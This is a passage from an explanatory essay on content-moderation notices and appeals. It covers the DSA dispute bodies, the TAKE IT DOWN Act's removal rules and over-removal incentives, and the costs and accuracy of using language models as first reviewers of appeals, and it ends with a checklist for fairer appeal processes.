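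Fiala and Husovec saw the draft DSA as a version of their proposal, but the final law left out much of what worked in the game. The outside bodies' decisions aren't binding, and a user who wins only gets their costs back. The platform generally pays the body's fee whether it wins or loses, so it saves little by sending the content and defending its decision. That may be one reason platforms default so often. A stronger design would make decisions binding and charge the platform more when it loses or fails to respond. In Content ID the claimant makes the decision, so the claimant should pay if an independent reviewer later finds the claim wrong.

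### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law passed in 2025, has no counter-notice procedure. It covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the depicted person's consent. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*). The duty applies broadly to websites and apps that host user-generated content. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, and people who post the images can face criminal penalties (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

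Supporters have good reasons for the short deadline. An intimate image can spread within hours, and removing it can't undo what people have already seen. When the FTC (2026), the federal agency responsible for the removal duty, announced the start of enforcement, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that AI allows anyone to become a target and that the law gives families recourse. A removal request would be nearly useless if the person in the image had to wait as long as an uploader does under the DMCA.

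However, someone can use the same process against a lawful image. The request must state a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, but unlike a DMCA notice, it needs no statement under penalty of perjury. The Act exempts matters of public concern from its criminal provision on images of adults, but not from the removal duty. Someone could therefore request the removal of a news photograph of a nude protest, and the photographer would have no right under the Act to contest the removal.

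The penalties also favor removal. Suppose a platform counts a wrongful removal as a loss of $100 and expects to pay the full penalty for ignoring a valid request. Under the threshold formula, it should remove anything that is more than about 0.2 percent likely to be a violation. The real threshold is higher because the FTC won't catch every failure, but the Act also protects platforms from liability for removing images in good faith.

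There is more early evidence about enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act than about the accuracy of removals. The FTC has sent warning letters and opened a website for complaints about platforms that remove images too slowly or offer no way to request removal. Those complaints can reveal under-removal but not how many lawful images platforms removed. FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving every request a tracking number and sending victims status updates.

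A platform can fill part of that gap without slowing removals. It can take the image down, tell the uploader why, and offer an appeal while the image stays offline. An uploader who wins gets the image back, and a real victim isn't exposed further during the appeal. The platform would also learn how many requests were false.

### Language models as first reviewers

In late 2025, YouTube creators complained that the company had rejected appeals within minutes, too quickly for anyone to have watched the videos. YouTube denied that automation was to blame. Earlier that year, people who had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts made similar complaints about Meta's appeals. A very fast rejection is good evidence that nobody watched a long video in full, but a person might have checked only the passage that the software flagged. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person reviewed an appeal, and the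 Appeals Centre couldn't see the content that led to most of Meta's suspensions.

A language model could help with appeals, whoever made those decisions. Suppose a model reads the 7,250 appeals in the first example and accepts 80 percent of the 2,500 justified ones and 5 percent of the 4,750 unjustified ones. Suppose again that human reviewers are always right.

| Design | Wrongful actions corrected | Violations restored | Appeals a person reads |
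|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | 2,000 | 238 | 0 |
| The model can accept appeals, and people read the rest | 2,500 | 238 | 5,012 |
| People read every appeal | 2,500 | 0 | 7,250 |

The second design is safer for users than the first because the model can't reject anyone. It saves 31 percent of the reading but restores 238 violations. In the EU, staff would still have to supervise the acceptances.

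The 80 percent figure is too optimistic if the same model made the original decision, because a model that missed the exception once will often miss it again given the same information. New evidence may help, so the platform could use the model to collect the critic's answers about whether the review discusses the clip and whether the studio granted a license, then show them to a person. Those answers may be false, and the platform should also test whether a persuasive but irrelevant explanation changes the model's verdict.

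Cost is a weaker reason for automating appeals than for automating first decisions. Human review of all 7,250 appeals would cost about $4,700 at the 65 cents per video that Levi and colleagues reported. A careful decision on fair use takes longer, but even at $10 each the total would be $72,500, or about 7 cents for each of the million original actions. The largest platforms would pay more. At the same $10 rate, reviewing the 165 million decisions that users have contested under the DSA would have cost $1.65 billion across all platforms. A platform that can't afford human review of every appeal should at least have a person read each appeal it intends to reject if an exception may apply or the user's account is at risk.

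### A checklist for notices and appeals

1. Give reasons that the person can answer. The notice should identify the rule and the exact passage, and disclose whether software made the decision. It should also list the exceptions in plain words, with a box for explaining which one applies, and state the deadline and what losing can cost. For the film review, it would give the start and end of the forty-second clip and ask whether the critic discusses it.

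2. Get an independent second look. The reviewer should not be the claimant, the person who made the first decision, or the same model reading the same information, and should decide before seeing the earlier verdict. The platform should set a deadline for the answer and reverse the action if the claimant misses it.

3. Restore the material during the appeal if a violation would do little harm. In the first example, 95 percent of all the actions were correct, but only 66 percent of the appealed ones were. With a removal threshold of 80 percent, as before, the platform should put appealed uploads back while it decides. Automatic restoration would attract more appeals from people who know they broke the rule. If they appealed as often as the wronged, the share of violations would return to 95 percent. The platform should therefore track that share and withdraw automatic restoration from people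 who abuse it. Intimate images and credible threats should stay offline, and disputed income should stay on hold.

4. Audit decisions that nobody appealed. In the first example, a random sample of 1,000 unappealed actions would contain about 48 wrong ones. From that result, the platform could estimate that between about 36,000 and 63,000 of its unappealed actions were wrong. It should reverse the mistakes it finds, sample each important exception separately, and audit a random sample of reported posts that it left up.
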